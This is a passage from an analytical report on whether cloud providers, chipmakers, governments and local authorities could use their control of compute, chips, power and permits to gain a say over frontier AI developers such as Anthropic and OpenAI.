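The providers also recovered much of their investment as revenue. By late 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. In internal documents, one provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models could compete. Such a provider expects to need the developer less each year, which should strengthen its position when the contract comes up for renewal.

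The published study describes no right to veto the training or release of a model. The redacted passages could include one, but the providers' own documents focus on cloud revenue, technology and equal access to products. That counts against premise 4, that outsiders would ask for shared control.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's commitments have since grown enormously. The amendment to its prospectus filed on 2 November 2026 contains the latest published breakdown by provider:

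| Provider | Amount ($ billions) | Period | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | None reported; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel any block of capacity not delivered |
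| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year by Sean's calculation. Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments are much higher, and they differ because they count different things. The two largest are in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

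| Total ($ billions) | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | Purchases of cloud computing from the four providers above and two smaller ones, Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| 542 to 567 | $417 billion of agreements with various providers, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of extra capacity from 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to 750 | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases signed by the 2 November filing | Rijo |
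| 900.9 | The same kinds of obligation in the 10 November filing, running to 2045 | EconoTimes |

Even the smallest total, $475 billion, includes money that Anthropic may never owe. Kahn reports that $389.9 billion of it is for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. That exactly equals the minimums for Google ($114.5 billion at the time), Amazon and Microsoft, plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic would pay SpaceX that much only if neither company ended the deal early.

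The $750 billion figure is also uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down a similar total from an earlier draft of the prospectus, and up to $150 billion of that total came from deals Anthropic was still negotiating.

The larger totals include conditional deals. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or comes from contracts that someone has a right to end. The remaining $681.6 billion or so is firmer, but a cloud company still earns it only as it builds the capacity and hands it over.

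### The 90-day exit from SpaceX

SpaceX said in a 2026 stock-market filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could leave on 90 days' written notice, the business publication Verdict reported. In September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the deal was worth up to $84.5 billion. By late October, further agreements had raised that maximum to $120.5 billion.

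Nobody can use the termination right yet. Cape Fear Advisors found in the November amendment that notice is possible only after initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore withdraw the first block of computing power by early April and the second by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, points out that SpaceX told the US securities regulator about the 90-day exit in June, while Anthropic's October filing showed these longer terms. Both accounts may have been accurate, since the companies kept signing new agreements between May and October.

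This is the only large contract under which a supplier could stop service without breach, and losing it would hurt Anthropic. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. SpaceX earned almost the same amount from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

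SpaceX would suffer too, because that customer brought in 34.5 percent of its revenue in the quarter. But SpaceX trains its own models and could use some of the chips itself, so it has a better fallback than a company that only rents them out.

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Its payments for firm long-term contracts rise steeply in 2027, but it expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable deals after September of that year. SpaceX's leverage will therefore probably peak in mid-2027. If Musk used that leverage to demand a say over Anthropic's models, this would meet premise 3 very well, but it would put two frontier developers partly under his control.

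### Several clouds and Anthropic Direct

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors, so they have mixed motives. As competitors, they might gain if Anthropic's service failed, since some of its users would switch to Google's Gemini or another rival model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could also "gain insight" into its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", as Forlini reports. For example, a cloud provider can see how much computing its customer is ordering and guess when a new model is coming.

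Amazon also lends to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets its targets for delivering compute. If Amazon fell behind, Anthropic could be short of both compute and credit.

Anthropic's main defence is to use several clouds at once. A developer with a single cloud would have nothing to run its models on if that provider stopped. Suppose instead that a developer gets a quarter of its computing from each of four providers and one stops. It is 25 percent short if the others have no spare capacity, and 10 percent short if each can add capacity equal to 5 percent of the original total. It could cut research before service to paying customers, so its revenue might barely fall at first.

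This defence works only if the developer can move its work between providers. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across different clouds. Less than two years after the FTC quoted a press report that using Amazon's chips might lock Anthropic in, the company had already done much of the work needed to switch. It still can't use chips that someone else has reserved.

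Anthropic Direct goes further by having partner companies find the land, secure the power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini reports that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. Cape Fear Advisors adds that Anthropic books space early but commits to chips only once it knows what it needs. It can therefore let chip suppliers compete for the space later.

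Each site also gives Anthropic somewhere to run its models that no rival cloud company operates, so it has a better alternative when it next negotiates with one. It will still depend on landlords, lenders and chip companies, and may even need Google's help to leave Google's cloud. In June, Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described more than a dozen preliminary leases and discussions about Google supporting them financially. Google has little reason to worry about Anthropic leaving its cloud, because Anthropic uses the chips that Google designs.

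### The four tests

Computing power is essential to Anthropic, but that alone doesn't give any one provider much leverage. At present, only SpaceX seems to supply so much that Anthropic might struggle to keep growing without it.

A cloud provider is harder to replace when computing capacity is scarce. In late 2023, some developers waited months to rent AI chips from the big clouds, according to the FTC. Supply still seems tight, since Anthropic says its short-term computing costs significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts. A developer that lost a provider in these conditions could find some replacement capacity, but it would pay a high price and probably get less capacity than it had before.

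The third test is whether the provider could withhold capacity without seriously harming itself. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would generally have to break their contracts, and they would risk losing a major customer for whom they have already built capacity. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract in September 2026. Smaller firms depend on Anthropic more. As Global Data Center Hub explains, builders rely on the tenant's promise to pay to finance the data centres, so a builder that fell out with Anthropic could lose its funding. Lambda will lose $34.9 billion of its deal with Anthropic if it does not secure a lease on its facility, so it is in no position to make demands about AI safety.

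Chip scarcity strengthens a cloud provider's bargaining position because the provider depends less on any one customer and the developer has fewer other clouds to choose from. One provider told the FTC's staff, in internal documents, that it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. A glut would strengthen the developer, because the provider would struggle to do either and the developer would have plenty of other clouds to choose from.

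Cloud providers clearly fail the fourth test, which is whether rival holders can act together. While Microsoft still had exclusive rights over some of OpenAI's sales, Amazon offered OpenAI $50 billion instead of supporting Microsoft's position. Google could have made demands of its own when it renegotiated its contract with Anthropic several times up to October 2026. The only published change in the final week was an increase in the minimum payment from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Google might have lost some of that business if it had demanded a veto.

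## Chipmakers and the governments behind them

AI developers can usually switch cloud providers if they dislike the terms, but they have much less choice further up the supply chain, where the same few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Chipmakers have so far used this dependence to sell more chips at high prices. Governments have used it to keep chips from rival states and, more recently, to collect money.

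### Where supply is tight

In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML estimated that it could make around 65 standard extreme ultraviolet machines that year, and it planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that a further 30 percent increase was possible in 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. By October, ASML no longer expected this to be enough in either year, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

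TSMC, which buys many of these machines, took about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced work is higher. In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had about 57 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Samsung had 22 percent and Micron 21 percent.

Chip design has become more competitive. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares shipments in the last quarter of 2025, converting each chip's computing power into the equivalent number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip:

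| Designer | Shipments (H100 equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Broadcom has no row of its own because it helps design Google's chips. Nvidia's share here is well below Akimitsu's 86 percent, probably because this count measures computing power rather than money and includes chips that Google and Amazon use themselves.

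A developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips could switch to Google, AMD or Amazon, though switching would take time. But TSMC makes the main AI chips of all four companies, so a developer would have almost no other source if TSMC refused to supply it through any of them.

### Who gets the chips

Companies reserve scarce chips long before they need them. Nvidia books factory time and memory, cloud companies order from Nvidia, and developers sign contracts with the cloud companies. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI需求仍在狂飙* (2026), a Chinese news report. Secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, puts them at $390 billion by November. Producing what it sold that quarter cost Nvidia about $29 billion, so the commitments equal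 more than three years of spending at that rate. A smaller chip designer has to compete for the memory and factory time that remain.

Nvidia considers more than price when deciding which customers to supply first. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. This gives Nvidia considerable discretion, in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, and it could hurt a customer by delivering late without refusing an order.

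A delay is costly because computing power is growing so fast. The shipments in the table add up to about 4.5 million H100 equivalents. The whole world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Suppose that a developer's computing power normally doubles every *T* months, and that everything it orders now arrives *d* months late. It then has only this fraction of the computing power it would otherwise have had:

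$$f = 2^{-d/T}$$

If *T* is 12 months, a three-month delay leaves the developer with 84 percent, a six-month delay with 71 percent and a one-year delay with half. A competitor that received its chips on time could use the difference to train a larger model or run more experiments.

The developer would also lose sales. If late chip deliveries had forced Anthropic to serve 10 percent fewer requests in the third quarter of 2026, it might have lost up to $1.7 billion in revenue, minus whatever it saved on computing.

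Nvidia would find it hard to target one independent developer with a delay, though, because large technology companies own most chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If Nvidia sent Microsoft fewer chips to punish Anthropic, Microsoft could decide which of its customers got less computing power.

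### Four features that make compute governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the best-known argument that outsiders could govern AI through its hardware. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but they argue that compute is easier to govern for four reasons:

- **Detectability:** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity.
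- **Excludability:** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, by contrast, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.
- **Quantifiability:** Regulators can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Concentration:** Few firms make the chips or the equipment behind them, and new ones would struggle to enter the market quickly.

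Large clusters of chips are still easy to detect. *The Closing Window* reports that most AI computing power remains in relatively few large data centres, although smuggled chips may leave no trace in official records. It also argues that governments could track newly made chips much more easily than those already sold, because so few factories make them.

Chips can also still be counted, as Epoch AI's public estimates show, though those estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) says that its figures for who owns AMD's chips rely mainly on estimates from 2024. Its totals also include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on. A government that could demand sales records would get a more accurate count.

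Concentration has changed the most. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data centre graphics processors at over 90 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's 65.5 percent, because Google's chips aren't graphics processors. Still, developers clearly have more alternatives to Nvidia than the older figure suggests, but no comparable alternatives to TSMC and ASML. A government that wanted to control supply in 2026 would therefore do better to start with the factories than with the chip designers.

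A cloud company can physically cut off a customer within minutes, though its long contracts usually forbid this. A chipmaker normally loses control of a chip once it sells it, so it can threaten to withhold its next generation of chips but not the ones a developer is already using. Governments are in a stronger position because they can change what the law allows.

Sastry and colleagues also consider ways to turn control of hardware into control of AI. One is to require several parties to consent before a risky training run can start, which would be an almost pure form of shared control. The contributors disagree about which ideas are desirable, and they warn that governing compute could itself concentrate power.

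Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a bargain that could produce shared control. Governments would let a company accumulate the newest chips only if it accepted oversight. In time, companies might need regulators' approval before starting large training runs or releasing high-risk models. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips. Belfield compares this with controls on nuclear materials and equipment. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

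In Belfield's proposal governments make the demand. Chipmakers have shown little sign of wanting to make it themselves.

### Why chipmakers have not asked for a say

Chipmakers earn more when developers train and run more models. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 93 percent of it from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so a $1 billion order brings in about $750 million after production costs. In a shortage, Nvidia could refuse one developer and lose little money, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. But it would have no commercial reason to use a veto to slow training, because slower training would reduce demand for its chips. Its $390 billion of supply commitments give it another reason to keep sales high.

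Competition also deters Nvidia from demanding a veto over models, because rival chipmakers could win customers by not demanding one. These rivals sometimes offer equity to win business. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each if it took the chips and AMD's share price hit certain targets. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom planned to sell Google's type of chip to outside customers such as Anthropic.

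TSMC faces much less competition, but it has built its business on making chips for companies that compete with one another. If it took sides on which models they could train, its customers would have a strong reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

Competition law could also be an obstacle, even if a chipmaker acted alone. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, for example by making a contract depend on obligations that have "no connection with the subject of such contracts". A developer could argue that a veto over its models has nothing to do with the sale of chips. American law gives a company more freedom to choose its customers, but Nvidia already attracts regulators' attention and would be taking a legal risk for a veto it doesn't seem to want.

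Chipmakers have instead bought shares in their customers. Nvidia has stakes in 13 listed and 229 private companies, according to Wallstreetcn. These investments help customers pay for more chips, so investors worry that some of the demand is circular. The chip firms that bought Anthropic's stock in November 2026 accepted non-voting shares. Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer. The acquisition could give Nvidia influence over how some models reach users, but not over what Anthropic or OpenAI trains.

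In 2025 ASML led a funding round for Mistral, a French AI developer, and reported that it had received a stake of about 11 percent and a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee. The committee is advisory, so the seat gives ASML a voice but not shared control. ASML got the seat by investing, not by threatening to withhold lithography equipment, which Mistral doesn't buy. The case suggests that a supplier can get a seat by asking for one, which makes it more significant that Nvidia and TSMC have publicly obtained nothing similar at Anthropic or OpenAI.

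### How states use the supply chain

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and it added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC uses American equipment, so the US government can tell it which customers not to serve.

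This proved effective against Huawei, the Chinese technology company, in 2020. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14 percent of its sales in 2019. After the United States tightened the rule in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and it made its last shipments to the company in September. TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter that year because other customers wanted the capacity. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands under pressure from the sanctions.

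This supports premise 3, that those who control a resource can credibly withhold it, because a supplier stopped deliveries and easily survived the loss. But the supplier acted because a government told it to, and Huawei gave up no control to get its supply back. Huawei worked with SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, to develop substitutes, and by 2023 it was selling phones with advanced Chinese-made processors. Withholding an input can weaken a company without producing a pact, especially when nobody offers the company terms it could accept.

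The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after pressure from Washington. In 2023 it also began to require licences for some of the older type. heise online's *Lithography systems* reported in October 2025 that ASML expected its Chinese revenue to collapse in 2026. But ASML, like TSMC, had plenty of other customers, and its total sales rose from €7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €11.7 billion a year later.

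Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese firms need a licence to supply them. It also restricts TSMC's use of its newest production methods abroad, so the most advanced factories stay in Taiwan and other countries continue to depend on them.

All three governments' controls mainly determine who may buy hardware and where it may go. A Chinese developer can't avoid them by promising to train its models more safely.

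### What Washington took in return

From 2025 the American government began to ask for something in exchange for its permission or money:

| Date | What the companies received | What the government took |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD: licences to sell certain weaker AI chips to China | 15 percent of the revenue |
| August 2025 | Intel: $8.9 billion from grants it had already been awarded | A stake of about 10 percent |
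| November 2025 | G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia: permission to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each | Security and reporting requirements |
| January 2026 | Nvidia: a route to licences for selling its stronger H200 chip to China | A 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the United States, testing there and a limit on volume |

Nvidia had a strong reason to accept the first of these deals. When the US government blocked sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. But the deal also depended on China, where the authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter after the agreement. In its November 2026 forecast, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from selling data centre computing chips to China, so the US government's share may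 not be worth much.

The January 2026 rule also affected who got scarce chips. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and sellers had to certify that they had enough supply for the United States. The US government was thus setting priorities that Nvidia would otherwise have set, but the rule gave it no say over what American buyers did with their chips.

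In the Intel deal, the government demanded shares in return for money it had already promised the company to build factories and support defence work, rather than in return for an export licence. President Donald Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks earlier. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but it gained the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business. That right discourages Intel from selling its factories, which gives the government some influence over a major decision about making chips, though not one about AI models.

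The security requirements for G42 and Humain came closest to controlling how a buyer used the chips. They were meant to keep the hardware from reaching unauthorized users, and they gave the US government no right to approve a model.

In June 2025, the same administration took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy the steelmaker. The share lets the president block decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. The administration could have tried to attach similar terms to chip licences, so the chip deals are better evidence of what it wanted in 2025 and early 2026 than of how much it could have obtained.

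## Electricity, land and local permits

Developers need buildings with electricity to use their chips. The federal government can decide which countries receive chips, but within the United States, town boards, utilities and state regulators have much of the control over where developers can run them. In 2026 these bodies refused more projects than before, mostly over noise, water and household electricity bills.

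### What a data centre needs before it can run

Frontier AI firms often leave data centre construction to a property company, which first needs land with suitable zoning (the local rules on what can be built where). If those rules allow data centres "by right", officials only check that the plans comply. Many places now require a special permit instead, which means public hearings and a vote that the company can lose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* describes this change in a study of 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026.

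The builder also asks the utility for a grid connection. The utility must check whether its lines and power stations can handle the load, and it may need to build more. A separate contract sets the electricity price. Gas turbines and diesel generators need air permits, and cooling systems need water.

| Requirement | Who can refuse | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use approval | Planning board and elected council | Usually months; a moratorium can add more than a year |
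| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Often years; up to seven in northern Virginia, its utility said in 2024 |
| Electricity contract | Utility and state utility commission | About seven weeks for one large Michigan contract in 2025 |
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | Up to a year from a complete application, for large sources |
| Water supply | Local utility or state agency | Varies; some cooling systems need very little |

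Developers pursue several of these at once, so the total wait is close to the longest single wait. If the grid connection takes four years, a town that takes six months to decide adds almost no delay. A town therefore gains little by delaying, though it can still end a project by refusing a permit.

### Local resistance in late 2026

Community opposition stopped 16 American data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to Relae figures reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren 2026). Local governments denied seven, zoning bans ended four and the builders withdrew the other five. The 16 projects were worth about $64 billion in total.

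Data Center Watch's numbers are higher because they include delays. Its *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in that quarter. The figure for the second quarter was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. A delayed project may still go ahead, so Relae's count is the better guide to what opponents prevented.

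In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to press reports quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio towns passed restrictions with about 70 percent of the vote or more. Monterey Park, California, had already banned data centres in June, with 86 percent in favour.

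Polls point the same way. In a Gallup survey that Jones (2026) presents in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. The Pew Research Center asked 10,548 adults in July and August about particular effects, and Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares their answers with those from January:

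| Data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax income for the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Many people told Pew that they were unsure or knew little about data centres, so these views could still change.

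These obstacles have not stopped the data center boom. Construction starts were still rising rapidly in October, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*. The $64 billion of projects stopped in the third quarter is about a tenth of what the largest cloud companies expected to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026, and some of those projects will probably be built elsewhere.

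### A Michigan township says no

In September 2025 Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres for a data centre. Two days later the builder, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township had no industrial land and so had unlawfully excluded a legitimate use. Goldman (2026), in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*, explains why the township settled within weeks. Its annual budget was about $1 million, and one official feared that losing in court could cost each homeowner tens of thousands of dollars. Its lawyers also warned that the builder could work with the University of Michigan, which does not have to follow local zoning in the same way.

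Without a deal, the township therefore faced a large legal bill and quite possibly the data centre as well. In Nash's model, a party with such a poor fallback gets little. The township got about $14 million, which was more than ten times its budget but less than 0.1% of the project's $16 billion cost. It also won limits on water use, noise and future expansion.

The township had bargained with a property company. Only after the settlement did OpenAI and Oracle announce the site as part of Stargate, their joint programme of data centres. A locality that wanted a promise about AI models would first have to find out which AI firm would use the building, and then get that firm to sign.

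### xAI's gas turbines

xAI shortened its wait for electricity by generating its own. Its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in 2024 and ran partly on gas turbines that had no air permit. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of them, with limits on emissions. For a second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company that they needed no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year.

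The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. The complaint describes at least 27 turbines that could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The Justice Department asked the court to let it intervene and end the case, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources".

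The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion. xAI's owner, SpaceX, could cover that with less than a month of Anthropic's payments at full delivery. An order to switch off the turbines would threaten xAI much more than the penalties.

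Mississippi's regulator could have required permits before xAI installed its turbines, when the company needed power quickly, but it chose not to. Residents who objected had to go to court after the turbines were running.

### What localities have won

Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated one of the most generous agreements of 2026. The builder will contribute more than $110 million to schools, parks, fire engines and other projects. It accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels, below the 70 that zoning allowed. The builder's maximum use of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 0.3 million once a recycled-water system is ready.

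In return, the county froze its zoning rules for the period of construction. If it later restricts the project, it is automatically in breach, and the builder can seek damages if the county does not fix the breach within 60 days. This protects the builder from new demands after it has spent its money. But the county also traded away some of its power to block the project, which is nearly the opposite of gaining shared control.

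Other agreements are weaker than they look. Builders in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, promised $20 million for a community foundation and a clean energy fund, but their agreement's noise section sets no decibel limit. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* criticises the agreement for using vague wording instead of measurable standards.

State regulators have won better terms on tariffs, the rules that set what each kind of customer pays for electricity. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 must pay for 85. This is a take-or-pay commitment like those in cloud contracts, and it keeps other customers from paying for power lines that nobody uses.

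| Place | Money | Tariffs and grid costs | Environmental terms | Say over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township | About $14 million | Oracle pays for power lines, a substation and batteries | Limits on water, noise and expansion | None |
| Frederick County | More than $110 million | None | Noise limit, less drinking water | None |
| Lancaster | About $20 million | None | Clean energy, 20,000 gallons of water a day | None |
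| Ohio | None | Minimum payments for up to 12 years | None | None |
| Southaven | None so far | None | None so far | None |

Oracle's payments at Saline, which Converge Digest reports, were part of the arrangements for its electricity supply rather than something the township won.

The Federation of American Scientists sorted the terms of ten agreements, including those in Frederick County and Lancaster, into 15 subjects, such as taxes, lighting and electronic waste. None of these subjects is about how anyone trains or uses AI. The limit on expansion at Saline comes closest, because it restricts how much computing the site can hold, but OpenAI is free to run any model there.

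Frontier developers have begun to make their own offers to local communities. OpenAI will add $40 million to its partner's existing $40 million community agreement in southern Ohio, and it promises that residents' priorities will shape the spending on schools and similar causes. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that even multimillion-dollar gifts do not seem to be changing public opinion.

A town that did ask for a say over AI would face constitutional limits. The US Supreme Court has held that when a government demands land or money in exchange for a building permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A town can ask for a wider road because the project's trucks will use it, but it would struggle to connect the release of a new model to any effect in the town. A builder could still voluntarily agree to give the town a say.

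### Applying the four tests

Electricity is essential, and so is somewhere to put the building. Any particular site is much easier to replace, at least until construction begins. Related Digital looked at four sites in Michigan before it chose Saline, and builders have identified at least 16 possible sites in the state. Suppose that each of *n* communities would refuse with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is

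$$P = 1 - r^n$$

If each community is 70 percent likely to refuse, a builder with 16 options has a 99.7 percent chance of finding a willing host. With four options, the chance is 76 percent. These figures overstate builders' chances because they assume communities decide independently, when in fact communities copy one another. But they help explain how strong local opposition and rapid construction can coexist.

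A developer without a grid connection can use private turbines for a while, though these need an air permit. It can also build abroad, as OpenAI plans to in Abu Dhabi, if it can get export licences for the chips and accept another government as host.

The third test is whether the holder can bear the loss from withholding the input, and towns pass it more easily than cloud providers. A town that refuses a new data centre loses only future taxes and jobs, whereas a cloud provider that cuts off a developer loses revenue it already depends on. Voters may even punish officials who approve a data centre. In Saline, one resident began a recall campaign against three board members. But towns often lack the legal right to refuse or the money to defend a refusal, and a utility usually has a duty to serve customers on reasonable terms.

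Local governments mostly fail the fourth test because they compete for investment. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund from one project and give back an estimated $529 million in property tax. Google obtained $124 million in tax breaks for a data centre in Van Buren Township, near Saline, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

### How localities could bargain together

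A state can make one decision for all its towns. In the example above, a single statewide decision with the same 70 percent chance of refusal would cut the builder's chance of success in Michigan from 99.7 percent to 30 percent. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centre permits. Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure, but Hannah Pingree, who will succeed her, has called for a pause. So has Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms.

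A state siting law could set minimum terms for every agreement, so that towns could not underbid one another. It could also pay for towns to hire lawyers, which would have helped Saline more than another public hearing.

Utility regulation has a similar effect and already exists in every state. A commission can apply one tariff to all large data centres, and a builder cannot avoid it by moving to the next county. Democrats won control of Georgia's commission in November after campaigns about electricity bills. But commissions deal with costs and reliability, and most have no authority over what customers use their electricity for.

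Builders can still move to another state, so the most effective agreement would cover a whole region. PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, could apply the same connection rules throughout its territory if federal regulators approved.

Moving decisions to the state can also take power away from towns. Michigan's governor was courting OpenAI months before Saline's residents heard of the project. The state already lets builders of large wind and solar farms seek approval from its utility commission when local rules are too restrictive. If it did the same for data centres, a township's vote would count for even less than Saline's did.

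## Governments: permission, purchase and punishment

A town can refuse a building but has no authority over the company that will use it. State attorneys general, defence departments and trade officials have more direct power over companies. Between October 2025 and December 2026, American officials set conditions on who controls OpenAI, shut Anthropic out of military work and caused it to withdraw its two most advanced models.

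### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state attorney general acts for the people the charity is meant to benefit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could therefore challenge a restructuring that harmed OpenAI's mission.

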